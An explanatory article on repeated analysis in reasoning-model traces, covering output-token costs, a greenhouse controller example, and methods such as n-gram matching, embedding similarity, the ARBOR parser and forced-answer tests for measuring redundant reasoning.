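# Repeated analysis of the same input in language-model reasoning: how it arises, what it costs and how it is reduced

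## Output budgets and what a reasoning model spends them on

A large language model writes by predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) from all the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work on a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, made the type familiar. The written work is called the reasoning trace, and a good deal of it usually helps. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a sequence of distinct operations, such as checking an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

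Traces also contain re-analysis, where the model goes back over input or a result it has already dealt with, although nothing relevant has changed. Providers charge for every token of it, and the user waits while the model generates it. In the worst case, it uses up the call's whole output budget before the model gives an answer. How much this matters depends on what the call costs, how long it takes and what is waiting for the answer.

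### One call, two phases

The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It then generates output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Processing a thousand tokens of prompt may take a fraction of a second, while generating a thousand tokens of output takes ten seconds at 100 tokens a second.

*Don't Overthink It*, a survey of efficient reasoning by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), divides a reasoning model's output into a reasoning process c = {c₁, c₂, …, cₜ}, made of successive steps, and a final answer y. The model generates the answer after the reasoning and in the same way, and both count toward one limit, the output budget. In OpenAI's interface, the developer sets this budget with a single parameter that caps reasoning and answer together, without reserving any of it for the answer.

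Reasoning can take up a large share of the output tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were visible to the user. OpenAI says a call normally uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. If the model reaches the token cap before it finishes, the call comes back marked "incomplete", possibly with no visible text, and the developer still pays for the input and the reasoning. A call that reaches the cap while the model is still reasoning is an overflow.

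### Why copying the input out is an extra

A model can access its input throughout generation without writing it out again. At each step, an operation called attention draws on stored representations of the earlier tokens, including the prompt, and weights some more than others. A sensor reading in the prompt is as accessible at output token 3,000 as at output token 3, though the model may not use it well.

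In most language models, however, attention runs only backwards, so the representation of an early token contains no information from later ones. If a prompt lists ten temperatures and then gives the limit they must respect, the model processes the temperatures without information about the limit. *PARTREP* (2026) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which later tokens carry more context than earlier ones. If the temperatures were repeated after the limit, the representations of the second copy could include information about it.

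*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested pasting the prompt in twice. With reasoning switched off, this improved the performance of popular models without increasing latency or the number of generated tokens. With reasoning switched on, the effect was neutral to slightly positive. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request by themselves, according to the paper. Plausibly, the first restatement in a trace provides some of the same benefit as a second copy in the prompt. That might justify restating the request once, but it is hard to see how it would justify doing so five times.

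### What a call costs and how long it takes

Two formulas cover most of what follows:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

time ≈ input processing time + output tokens ÷ generation speed

The first formula is the standard billing rule with the output split into its two parts. OpenAI adds a term for cached input, which is prompt text that the provider has kept from an earlier call and sells at a discount. It also notes that a higher reasoning effort doesn't change a model's price per token but can change how many tokens it uses. The second formula is approximate because it ignores network delays and queues, and because generation speed varies with load.

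OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same $8 and $40 for the company's top public model. Output costs five times as much as input for all three models, and also for the older models in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

Repeating text in the prompt is therefore cheaper and faster than repeating it in the reasoning trace. On GPT-6.2 Sol, pasting a second copy of a 500-token prompt into the input costs a tenth of a cent and adds little time. If the model writes those 500 tokens in its trace, they cost half a cent and take five seconds at 100 tokens a second. Caching widens the price gap, because a cached input token costs a hundredth as much as an output token. With very long prompts, memory and computation also matter, since a full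 second copy doubles the memory that holds the stored representations and quadruples the attention computation during prefill. *PARTREP* therefore copies only the least predictable tokens, and keeps most of the gain with 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the prefill computation that full repetition needs.

### The controller loop

A slow answer is a nuisance in a chat, but it can be a more serious problem when software is waiting to act on it. A controller is a model that software calls repeatedly to read the state of a system and return an action. The control interval is the time between one scheduled decision and the next.

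Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model…*, ran such a loop on a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo, with a five-minute control interval. Software first writes out the temperature and CO₂ level of each zone, their latest changes, the outdoor conditions, the previous action and the permitted range of each actuator. The model reasons and returns a JSON object (structured text that a program can read) with seven numbers, one for each of the four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan. A parser checks that all seven fields exist and hold numbers, and clips any value outside its range. The simulator applies the result and holds it until the next decision, when the loop starts again with fresh measurements.

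Shioda and colleagues store the reasoning text for later study. Only the seven checked numbers reach the building's equipment, whether the trace is 200 tokens long or 20,000.

Re-analysis is repetition within a single trace, while the prompt stays fixed. Checking the sensors again in the next call is not re-analysis, even if the model writes the same sentences, because the measurements are new and the controller has to find out whether the state has changed.

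The model may fail to return a valid action because it overflowed its output budget, left out a field or wrote a word where a number belongs. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API* (2026), reports that after an overflow a program receives reasoning items, no message, an empty text field and a non-zero count of output tokens. The parser has nothing to pass on, so the surrounding software needs a fallback. It can keep the last command, call the model again or apply a fixed rule. Keeping the last command is fine while the system is calm but risky just after a disturbance. A second call costs as much as the first and may fail in the same way. A fixed rule has to exist already, which weakens the case for using the model.

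Such failures can be rare and still matter. When Shioda and colleagues sampled 480 actions from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, 476 were valid. They left the other four out of the analysis, which is reasonable offline and impossible in a running building. Their simulated system operates ten hours a day, or 120 decisions, so the same failure rate would mean about one missing command per day. (They do not report why the four failed, and overflow is only one candidate.)

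### A worked example

Suppose a controller reads ten temperature sensors in a greenhouse and returns a 60-token JSON command. Its output budget is 4,096 tokens, and the model generates 100 tokens a second. One pass over the readings takes 250 tokens of reasoning. The prompt has 500 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds to process, and nothing is cached. The prices are those of GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Run | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Time | Cost | Command |
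|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 250 | 60 | 3.3 s | $0.0041 | yes |
| Five passes | 1,250 | 60 | 13.3 s | $0.0141 | yes |
| Never stops | 4,096 | 0 | 41.2 s | $0.0420 | none |

For the first row, the input costs 500 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0010 and the output costs 310 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0031. The time is 0.2 + 310 ÷ 100 = 3.3 seconds. On GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, every cost would be four times as high.

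Five passes produce the same command as one, but they cost about three and a half times as much and take four times as long. Whether this matters depends on the control interval. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, the extra passes add about $3 a day, and a command that takes 13 seconds still arrives in time. At one decision every ten seconds, the controller makes 8,640 calls a day, the extra passes raise the daily bill from about $35 to about $122, and the command arrives after the next decision was due, when the state it was based on may no longer hold.

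The run that never stops fails at either interval, even though 41 seconds fits easily into five minutes, because it uses up its output budget before writing the command. The budget has room for sixteen full passes and the command. Each extra pass up to that limit adds two and a half seconds and a quarter of a cent, and a seventeenth leaves no room for the command. A larger budget would raise the limit but not remove it. With the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI suggests, a model that never stops would run for more than four minutes, cost 25 cents and still return nothing.

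Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. If it raised the output speed from 100 to 250 tokens a second, the five-pass run would generate its output in about 5.2 seconds and cost 11.3 cents. Without fast mode, the one-pass run generates its output in 3.1 seconds and costs 1.6 cents.

### Kinds of repetition

Those extra passes might contain three kinds of repetition that *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines by what a trace has already established rather than by its wording. A restatement repeats a result without deriving it. A re-derivation works out a result that the trace has already derived, after the model has moved on to other things. A redundant re-verification checks a result again although nothing it depends on has changed. A loop is a fourth kind, a stretch that repeats the same or nearly the same text over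 and over.

Here is an invented trace for the greenhouse. The controller is prompted to set the fan to 60% if the mean temperature is above 26.0 °C. The readings are 25.1, 25.8, 26.4, 26.0, 27.9, 26.3, 25.7, 26.6, 26.2 and 27.0.

| Line | Text of the trace | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The readings add up to 263.0, so the mean is 26.3. | derives a result |
| 2 | That is above 26.0, so the fan goes to 60%. | derives the action |
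| 3 | Check: 26.3 − 26.0 = 0.3, which is positive. Good. | verifies, for the first time |
| 4 | So the mean is 26.3 and the limit is 26.0. | restatement |
| 5 | Adding the ten values gives 263.0. Divided by ten, that is 26.3. | re-derivation |
| 6 | Is 26.3 really above 26.0? Yes, by 0.3. | redundant re-verification |
| 7 | Wait, the fan. Wait, the fan. Wait, the fan. … | loop |

The command is ready after line 2, and line 3 is cheap insurance. Nothing from line 4 onwards changes it.

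Suppose that after line 3 the model had noticed that sensor 5, at 27.9, looks faulty, and had computed the mean of the other nine. The result is 26.1 and the fan still goes to 60%. This step would look much like line 5, with the same additions and the same conclusion, but it would be new work because the set of readings had changed. Conversely, in a logic-puzzle trace that Li and colleagues analyze, the model derives at step 88 what it had already established at step 68, in entirely new words. Repetition is therefore hard to detect automatically, because wording is a poor guide to whether a step is new.

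The kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Line 5 could count as a first check of the addition, since line 3 checked only the comparison. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when four human annotators reviewed their labels. The annotators counted some text as repetition that the system had labeled as restatement.

### Re-analysis and overthinking

The literature usually uses the term "overthinking", which covers more than repeated analysis of the same input. Yue and colleagues define it as a tendency to produce reasoning that is unnecessarily long, redundant or overly complex. They describe two typical forms: a full chain of reasoning for a question like "What is 2 + 3?", and repeated reflection by a model with too little confidence in its intermediate results. Only the second necessarily involves returning to earlier steps.

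*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorts overthinking by the stage at which it occurs. A model may propose many approaches without exploring the promising ones far enough, develop a trivial problem at enormous length, or fail to stop once it has a correct answer. Re-analysis belongs mostly to this last stage, but not all overthinking there is re-analysis. A model that already has a correct solution and looks for a different one is overthinking without repeating anything, so Li and colleagues exclude that case from their repetition category.

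In the greenhouse example, a trace that considered six fan strategies once each before settling on the obvious 60% would be long but not repetitive, whereas lines 1 to 4 of the table repeat the same analysis in a short space. Repeating a step can occasionally be worthwhile. If line 1 had contained an addition error, the model could have caught it at line 5.

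## Finding repeated analysis in a reasoning trace

A person can read one trace line by line and mark the repeats, as in the greenhouse table. Measuring repetition across thousands of traces requires software, and the simplest software compares wording.

### Matching word sequences

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive tokens (a 30-gram) appears in it at least 20 times. Applying this rule takes little compute and needs no second model.

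The rule is also strict, to avoid false alarms. Pipis and colleagues tested looser settings on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school contest, with the models always picking the most likely next token. The strict rule flagged 4% of QwQ-32B's responses as looping, while a looser rule that required a 10-gram to appear only ten times flagged 49%. When Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as responses in which the model had good reason to write out a formula several times.

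Because the rule is strict, it misses a lot of repetition. Suppose the greenhouse controller copies its 250-token pass over the sensors word for word. In the five-pass run, each 30-gram would normally appear only five times. The rule would miss even the run that never stops, because 4,096 tokens have room for little more than sixteen passes. It is better at detecting short repeated phrases. "Wait, the fan." is about five tokens long, so 25 copies in a row would trigger the rule.

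The rule doesn't detect repeated analysis that is reworded each time. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues examine, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B has to split twelve letters into pairs and write each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. It repeatedly works out, in slightly different sentences, that each word consists of its two letters in order, and only later starts repeating the same sentence. The rule flags the response because of the later stage and misses the earlier one. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also reports that a shift in meaning comes before the visible repetition in loops.

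Li and colleagues ran the strict rule on 11,718 traces from the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and it flagged three. They then shortened the n-gram to five tokens to flag more. By their labels, 97% of what the shorter n-gram flagged was either work the model was doing for the first time or filler such as "Let me see".

### Comparing meaning

An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how similar the passages are, and it equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

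Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, apply this to the part of a trace that ends with the first correct answer. They divide it into N sentences and slide a window of αN sentences along it, moving βN sentences at a time (both rounded down, with β smaller than α). Each of the M windows gets a vector v, and the score is the average similarity of neighboring windows:

internal redundancy degree = [cos(v₁, v₂) + cos(v₂, v₃) + … + cos(vₘ₋₁, vₘ)] ÷ (M − 1), with m = M

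On 20 problems from each of three benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on average than human solutions or the output of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The score is only meaningful as a comparison, because neighboring windows overlap and so share text even in a trace without repetition. Consecutive steps of a sound argument also tend to be about the same thing, and Zhen and colleagues warn that very low similarity may indicate abrupt jumps.

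To label individual passages, Li and colleagues flag a window when its similarity to the previous one exceeds a threshold of between 0.911 and 0.956, depending on the task. Because this method compares only neighboring windows, it can catch a paraphrase that directly follows the original but not a return to something from fifty steps earlier. Searching the whole trace for the most similar step is also unreliable. In Li and colleagues' logic puzzle, the model first derives the result of step 88 at step 68, but the closest match for step 88 is a recap of the clues at step 53. Similarity measures can also flag new work as repetition, such as calculating the greenhouse average without the faulty sensor.

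In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) tested detectors on worked solutions to grade-school math problems, to which they had added steps that were true but made no progress, including exact copies, paraphrases and circular statements. Their own measure combines similarity to the previous step with three other signals, one of which is how much a step changes the overall context. It caught all of the copies and over 98% of the paraphrases, but it also marked about half of the original human-written steps, nearly all of them as wordy rather than removable. A planted copy presumably sits right next to its original, which is the easiest case for a method that compares neighboring steps.

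Models that score whether each step is correct did far worse at this, which is unsurprising because a copy of a correct step is also correct. One with 72 billion parameters kept 84% of the exact copies.

### The rumination rate

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) read DeepSeek-R1's traces by hand and found that the stages follow a consistent order. The model defines the problem, works through it to a first answer (the "bloom cycle"), reconsiders that answer in some number of "reconstruction cycles", and settles on a final answer. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark these stages in 400 traces, using rules and examples they supplied, and inspected the result. The traces came from math problems, questions accompanied by misleading text, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. The problem definition was about the same length in all four tasks,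 and the traces differed mainly in how long the model spent on reconstruction.

In a reconstruction cycle, the model may try a new approach and follow it through, try one and drop it, or go back to an approach it has already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call only the last of these rumination. In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. In cycle 2 it fixes one person's seat instead and gets 240, which is wrong, but the approach is new. In cycle 13 it fixes a seat again and gets 240 again, which is rumination. By cycle 20 it has used another new approach and got 480, which is also wrong.

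One might expect the rumination rate to be the share of cycles that ruminate. Marjanović and colleagues do define it as the frequency of redundant reconsiderations, but they measure it from the words of the trace, without counting cycles. One measure is the share of 5-grams that are repeats. The other is the variety of the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) ÷ log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace and p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word. Rumination should raise the first measure and lower H.

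Both measures moved in that direction as math problems got harder. The rate also varied a lot between the four tasks, but it did not correlate with the total length of the traces or the time spent on reconstruction. So a model can spend a long time reconsidering and still be doing mostly new work.

The cycles are more informative than the rate. Five words is so short that a counting problem will produce phrases like "the number of ways to" whether or not the model ruminates. Length alone can also shift both measures, because longer texts tend to repeat more phrases and introduce fewer new words, and harder problems usually produce longer traces. The lack of a link to length across tasks is some evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out within math. Neither measure is likely to detect an analysis that the model repeats in new words.

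### Using a language model as a judge

A language model can also read the steps and judge which ones are repeats. *CoTJudger* (2026) prompts a model to pair each redundant step with the one earlier step it repeats, and tells it that a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to label pairs of steps as novel or redundant, then trains a detector on the labels. The annotation cost about $2,000. The detector is meant for stopping a model while it runs. It rarely mistakes a new step for a repeat, but as a result it misses some repeats.

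A judge's findings depend on the definition in its prompt. The prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026) usually treats an extra check as redundant if the reasoning was already correct. Line 3 of the greenhouse trace, the first and only check so far, would therefore count as redundant, as would an erroneous step that leads nowhere or a second method that confirms the answer. This may be a reasonable way to find useless text, but it doesn't distinguish repeated text from other useless text. The forced-answer measurements in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) likewise test whether the model still needs a step, not whether the step repeats anything.

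### ARBOR

ARBOR, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, uses a language model only to record what each step does. Fixed rules then determine whether the step is a repeat.

The parser, Qwen3.8-27B, assigns each step one of seven operations and records the content that the operation applies to.

| Operation | What happens in the step | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | the model works out a result | adds the result below the one it depends on |
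| Assume | the model adopts a hypothesis | opens a branch |
| Verify | the model checks a result | records the verdict |
| Prune | the model rejects a result or hypothesis | closes that branch |
| Confirm | the model commits to an answer | marks the answer |
| Restate | the model repeats a result without deriving it | records the restatement |
| Meta | nothing of substance ("Let me think") | none |

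The parser writes the content in a fixed vocabulary for each task, so "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry. Its input is fifteen steps at a time, plus the fifteen before them, with no summary of what the trace has established. On each task, it agrees with the reference labels for at least 89% of steps. Language models produced those labels, and a human resolved the disagreements. Li and colleagues developed the parser on the same 120 traces, so its accuracy on new traces could be lower.

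The engine is an ordinary program that builds a tree from the parser's records. Each node holds an intermediate result or hypothesis, along with everything established on the way to it. For every new step, the engine finds the node that the step refers to and applies the operation. This defines a repeat by how a step relates to an earlier state of the reasoning, regardless of how either is worded. The same records always produce the same tree, and each label identifies the earlier node that the step repeats.

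In the greenhouse trace, line 1 would create a node for the mean of 26.3. Line 5 derives the same mean from the same ten readings, so the engine would find the existing node and report a re-derivation. Leaving out sensor 5 would add the assumption that the sensor is faulty, which would open a new branch with the mean of 26.1 as a new node.

ARBOR has four types of repetition. Two of them, re-derivation and redundant re-verification, appear in lines 5 and 6 of the greenhouse trace. In the third, derive-after-prune, the model derives something from a hypothesis it has already rejected. In the fourth, subgoal churn, the model sets a subgoal, works on others, and then sets the first one again without having made progress on it.

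The logic puzzle gives clues about which person lives in which house. At step 66, the model splits the problem into two cases, and at step 68 it derives a result. It drops Case 2 at step 86, although that case could still lead to the solution. At steps 87 and 88, it derives the result of step 68 again. Steps 68 and 88 have no n-gram in common, but the parser turns them into the same entry, and the engine finds that the tree already contains it, so the repeat adds no information. At step 90, the model derives something that contradicts the assumption of Case 1, and at step 112 it drops that case too.

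Whether the engine counts two matching calculations as a repetition also depends on the subgoal each one serves. In the 24 Game, the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model tries (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) at step 50, gets 30 and rejects it. At step 53 it tries (2 × 3) × (2 + 3), which also gives 30. The engine records a repetition because the model was pursuing no particular subgoal either time. If the model had needed the calculation for a different subgoal at step 53, the engine would have treated that step as legitimate reuse.

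### How well ARBOR finds repetition

Li and colleagues had four researchers in language processing judge in context whether flagged steps were repetitions. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the simpler detectors to flag about as much text as ARBOR did.

| Detector | Flagged steps confirmed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOR | 28 of 44 | 64% | 37% |
| Sentence similarity | 28 of 45 | 62% | 45% |
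| Word sequences | 22 of 45 | 49% | 31% |

A detector's precision is the share of its flagged steps that the annotators confirmed as repeats. Its recall is the share of all confirmed repeats, from all detectors, that it flagged.

ARBOR has higher precision than sentence similarity only because of one step that an annotator couldn't decide on, and its recall is lower. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer ARBOR's tree to a similarity threshold for finding repeats alone, and Li and colleagues call the two comparable. The tree is much better at finding other failures. For deductions that the earlier results don't support, ARBOR's precision was 78%, compared with 9% and 11% for the simpler methods. Unlike a similarity score, it also identifies which earlier result a step repeats, and in what way.

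### What repetition cost Qwen3-8B

Li and colleagues then used ARBOR to measure repetition in the 11,718 Qwen3-8B traces. These came from logic puzzles (the ZebraLogic benchmark), the 24 Game, and planning problems such as stacking blocks in a given order (PlanBench).

| Type | Share of all tokens | Traces with at least one | Median steps back: logic / 24 Game / planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | 1.0% | 59% | 29 / 70 / 55 |
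| Derive-after-prune | 1.0% | 56% | 12 / 79 / 73 |
| Redundant re-verification | 1.2% | 82% | 21 / 15 / 39 |
| Subgoal churn | 0.2% | 29% | not defined / 82 / not reported |

The four types add up to about 3.4% of tokens, with a little double counting where one step belongs to two types. The share is 4.4% in the logic puzzles, 8.7% in the 24 Game and 1.0% in planning. The last column of the table gives the distance to the earlier state, usually dozens of steps, which is much too far for a method that compares neighboring steps to detect.

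Most of this repetition had little effect. A repeated check changed the verdict in 0.5% of cases in the logic puzzles, 0.8% in the 24 Game and 4.9% in planning. When the verdict did change in planning, however, the model rejected something within ten steps in 38% of cases, compared with 16% when the verdict stayed the same. When the model had derived a result twice, its later work usually built on the first derivation.

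Li and colleagues conclude that repetition harms the answer less than the other failures they study, which are abandoning a workable line of reasoning and making unsupported deductions. Among traces of the same length on the same task, those with an unsupported deduction had 2.9 times higher odds of ending in a wrong answer than those without one. The odds ratio was 0.98 for re-derivation, which is practically no difference, and 0.37 for redundant re-verification. A model with a correct solution may simply have more to check, so the last figure doesn't mean that repeated checking produces correct answers.

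However, they also found that among attempts at the same problem, those with a re-derivation had about 1.5 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer. A model that is stuck may re-derive more, and the data can't separate this from harm done by the repetition itself. Still, calling re-derivation "less harmful than the other failures" is safer than calling it "harmless".

Repetition wasn't the main reason traces overflowed their output budget, either. More of the budget went to dead ends, steps from which the model could no longer reach a correct solution. In the logic puzzles, dead ends took up 58% of the tokens in traces that overflowed and 25% in traces that reached an answer. The gap was smaller in planning (65% and 50%) and in the 24 Game (46% and 32%). For 441 traces that overflowed, another attempt at the same question had finished. Li and colleagues estimate that recovering all the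 tokens spent on repetition would have let only 2% of these traces finish too. Derive-after-prune was the only type of repetition they found more often in traces that overflowed, and the branch the model returned to was usually a dead end.

### Why the token share is a low estimate

The 3.4% figure leaves out much of what a reader would call repetition, most clearly plain restatements, which ARBOR records but doesn't count among its four types. In a follow-up, one annotator looked at 45 restatements and accepted 21 as repetition. These were 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own results, but only 5 of the 20 that restated information from the puzzle. Copying out the input still uses tokens, though, and it could be most of the repetition in a controller that keeps listing its sensor readings.

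The count also omits the text around a repeat. In one 24 Game trace, the model has found 8 × (1 + 1 + 1) and keeps checking it. Before one of these checks, it writes that there may be a mistake and that it will check again. Those sentences exist only because of the repeated check, but the parser labels them "meta", so their tokens aren't counted.

ARBOR also misses some repeats of the types it is meant to find, partly because of parser errors. The annotators' test allows a rough correction. If 64% of the flagged text is repetition, and that repetition is 37% of all repetition, then repetition makes up 3.4% × 0.64 ÷ 0.37, or about 6%, of tokens. This estimate is based on only 65 confirmed steps and assumes that they are typical in length. It also leaves out any repeats that all three detectors missed, so the true share is probably higher.

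ARBOR's labels also differed sharply from the annotators' judgments on text flagged by sentence similarity, which is another sign of undercounting. By ARBOR's labels, only 5% of that text was repetition, hardly more than the 3% expected from picking steps at random. The annotators confirmed 62% of the flagged steps they saw. The samples are small and the units differ, but a gap this large suggests that ARBOR's definition of repetition is much narrower than a reader's.

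It is unclear how far the figures apply to other models and tasks. All the traces come from the Qwen3 family, and the parser would need to be retuned and validated again for any other family. Within Qwen3, re-derivation and redundant re-verification were rarer in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but not rarer still at 32 billion. The traces also contain almost no verbatim loops, so the figures provide little evidence about models that get stuck in such loops.

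The tasks are all puzzles and planning problems with a finite number of possibilities and answers that a program can check. ARBOR needs both properties to decide whether a branch is a dead end, but it can spot a repeat with only a fixed vocabulary and a record of what the trace has established. This part of the method might suit a controller that reads the same ten sensors and sets the same fan at every call, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

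## How much of a trace can be cut without changing the answer

Researchers can test how much of a trace is needed by cutting it short, making the model answer from what is left and checking the answer. If the answer is still correct, the model did not need the part that was cut. By this measure, half of a trace or more is usually unnecessary, while ARBOR, which labels steps instead, labeled about 3.4% of tokens as repetition. Both figures can be right, because text can be unnecessary without repeating anything.

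### The forced-answer test

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues run the test on finished traces that ended in a correct answer:

1. Split the trace into N steps. A new step starts at a blank line or at a word such as "So", "Wait" or "However", and fragments under 12 words join the step before them.
2. Keep the first k steps, then add the marker that ends the model's thinking and a short request for the final answer.
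3. Compare the model's answer with the correct one.
4. Do this for every k from 1 to N. The smallest k that gives a correct answer is k*.

The redundancy ratio is the share of steps that come after that point:

ρ = 1 − k*/N

This example uses lines 1 to 6 of the greenhouse trace, without the loop. The correct command sets the fan to 60%. Line 1 gives the mean of 26.3 and the prompt gives the rule, so a model forced to answer after line 1 would very probably return 60%. In that case, k* = 1, N = 6 and ρ = 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. Only lines 4 to 6, half of the trace, repeat anything. ρ also counts line 2, which states the action for the first time, and line 3, the first check, because the model could have answered without them.

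Real traces can be more extreme. One problem says that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b, and asks for a + b. DeepSeek-R1 establishes in its first step that x can be anything except 0, so a and b are both 0. It then writes 85 more steps, which gives a ρ of 98.8%. Many of them derive the same result again in different ways. In others, which are useless but not repeats, the model considers whether "log" means the natural logarithm or a logarithm with base x. At the other extreme, all 45 steps in the trace for a problem about converting between number bases were necessary, so ρ was 0.

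A third trace, about seating people in a circle, has 141 steps and a k* of 1, although step 1 only sets up the calculation. Whichever model answered from that step had to do the arithmetic itself. A high ρ therefore doesn't mean the answer was already in the text.

### Results for four models

Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces per problem from each of four models, using 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 ended correctly. The researchers also gave the shortened traces to an outside judge, the non-reasoning model GPT-4o mini, and checked its answers in the same way.

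| Model | GSM8K: own answer | GSM8K: outside judge | MATH-500: own answer | MATH-500: outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% |

ρ ranged from 61% to 93% when the model answered from its own trace, and from 31% to 60% with the outside judge. The median k* was one step in six of the eight model-benchmark combinations.

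Harder problems need more of the trace. Between the easiest and the hardest level of MATH-500, ρ fell from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-7B and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 needed 1.6 steps on average at the easiest level and 19 at the hardest.

Zhai and colleagues report 69% for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 in their main table, but they got about 76% with every setting when they varied the rule for merging short fragments. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

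The researchers also deleted single steps from the traces and left the rest in place. This changed the answer for about 1% of the steps tested on MATH-500 and 4% on GSM8K. The other steps can't necessarily all be deleted together. If a trace contains the same result in two places, deleting both might change the answer even if deleting either one alone doesn't.

### Using the model's own answer as the yardstick

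*Stop When Reasoning Converges*, by Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, identifies the earliest step at which the model, if forced to answer, gives the same answer it eventually gave, whether or not that answer was right. Across five models and five benchmarks, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after this step.

The two yardsticks pick out the same step when a trace ends correctly, because the model's final answer is the correct answer, but they differ when a trace ends wrongly. Suppose the greenhouse controller adds up the readings wrongly in line 1, arrives at 40% and keeps that answer to the end. The trace has no ρ, but the model still reached its own final answer at some step, and everything after that step counts as text that could be cut. The yardstick based on the model's own final answer needs no answer key, so it can be used for a controller even when nobody knows the ideal action.

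Both teams tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but Zhai and colleagues report 91% after k*, while Min and colleagues report just over half. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems, since Min and colleagues included the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), olympiad problems and graduate-level science questions, on which a model is less likely to be right after one step. A share of all tokens also gives more weight to long traces than an average over traces does, and hard problems tend to have long traces.

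Both methods count from the first time the model reaches its answer, even if it then drops that answer and returns to it much later, so neither shows that the model had settled on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for a more definite turning point. They force an answer after every sentence, record the model's confidence in it, and find the sentence that raises this confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model tends to reach its answer suddenly. After the largest rise, confidence stayed closer to its level with the full trace than to its level with no trace.

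This turning point came after 13–23% of the tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, so it varied more with the model than with the task.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces. When they cut a trace at the turning point and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and changed a fifth of the numbers after the turning point, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers instead, the figures were 27% and 72%. They conclude that the later text has little to no effect on the answer. But changing half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, although the text up to the turning point was intact. This suggests a weaker conclusion, that the model could have answered without the later text but still used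 it when it was there.

### Questions that hardly need a trace

Zhai and colleagues make their first cut after step 1, so if a model can answer from the question alone, k* is 1 and ρ is close to 100%, whatever the trace contains.

Models must often be able to answer easy questions without a trace. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) compared models with thinking switched on and off. Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 75% of GSM8K problems in an average of 118 words with thinking off, and 92% in 1,022 words with it on. On a set of first-grade arithmetic problems, it solved 97% without thinking and 100% with it, using seven times as many words. A high ρ on such problems therefore reflects how easy the questions are more than it reflects the quality of the trace.

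The outside judge's results fit this explanation. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, ρ drops by almost 60 points when GPT-4o mini gives the answers. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Alternatively, Qwen3 may be able to solve more of the problem by itself from a short opening than a weaker model can. Either way, ρ depends on both the shortened trace's content and the model that reads it.

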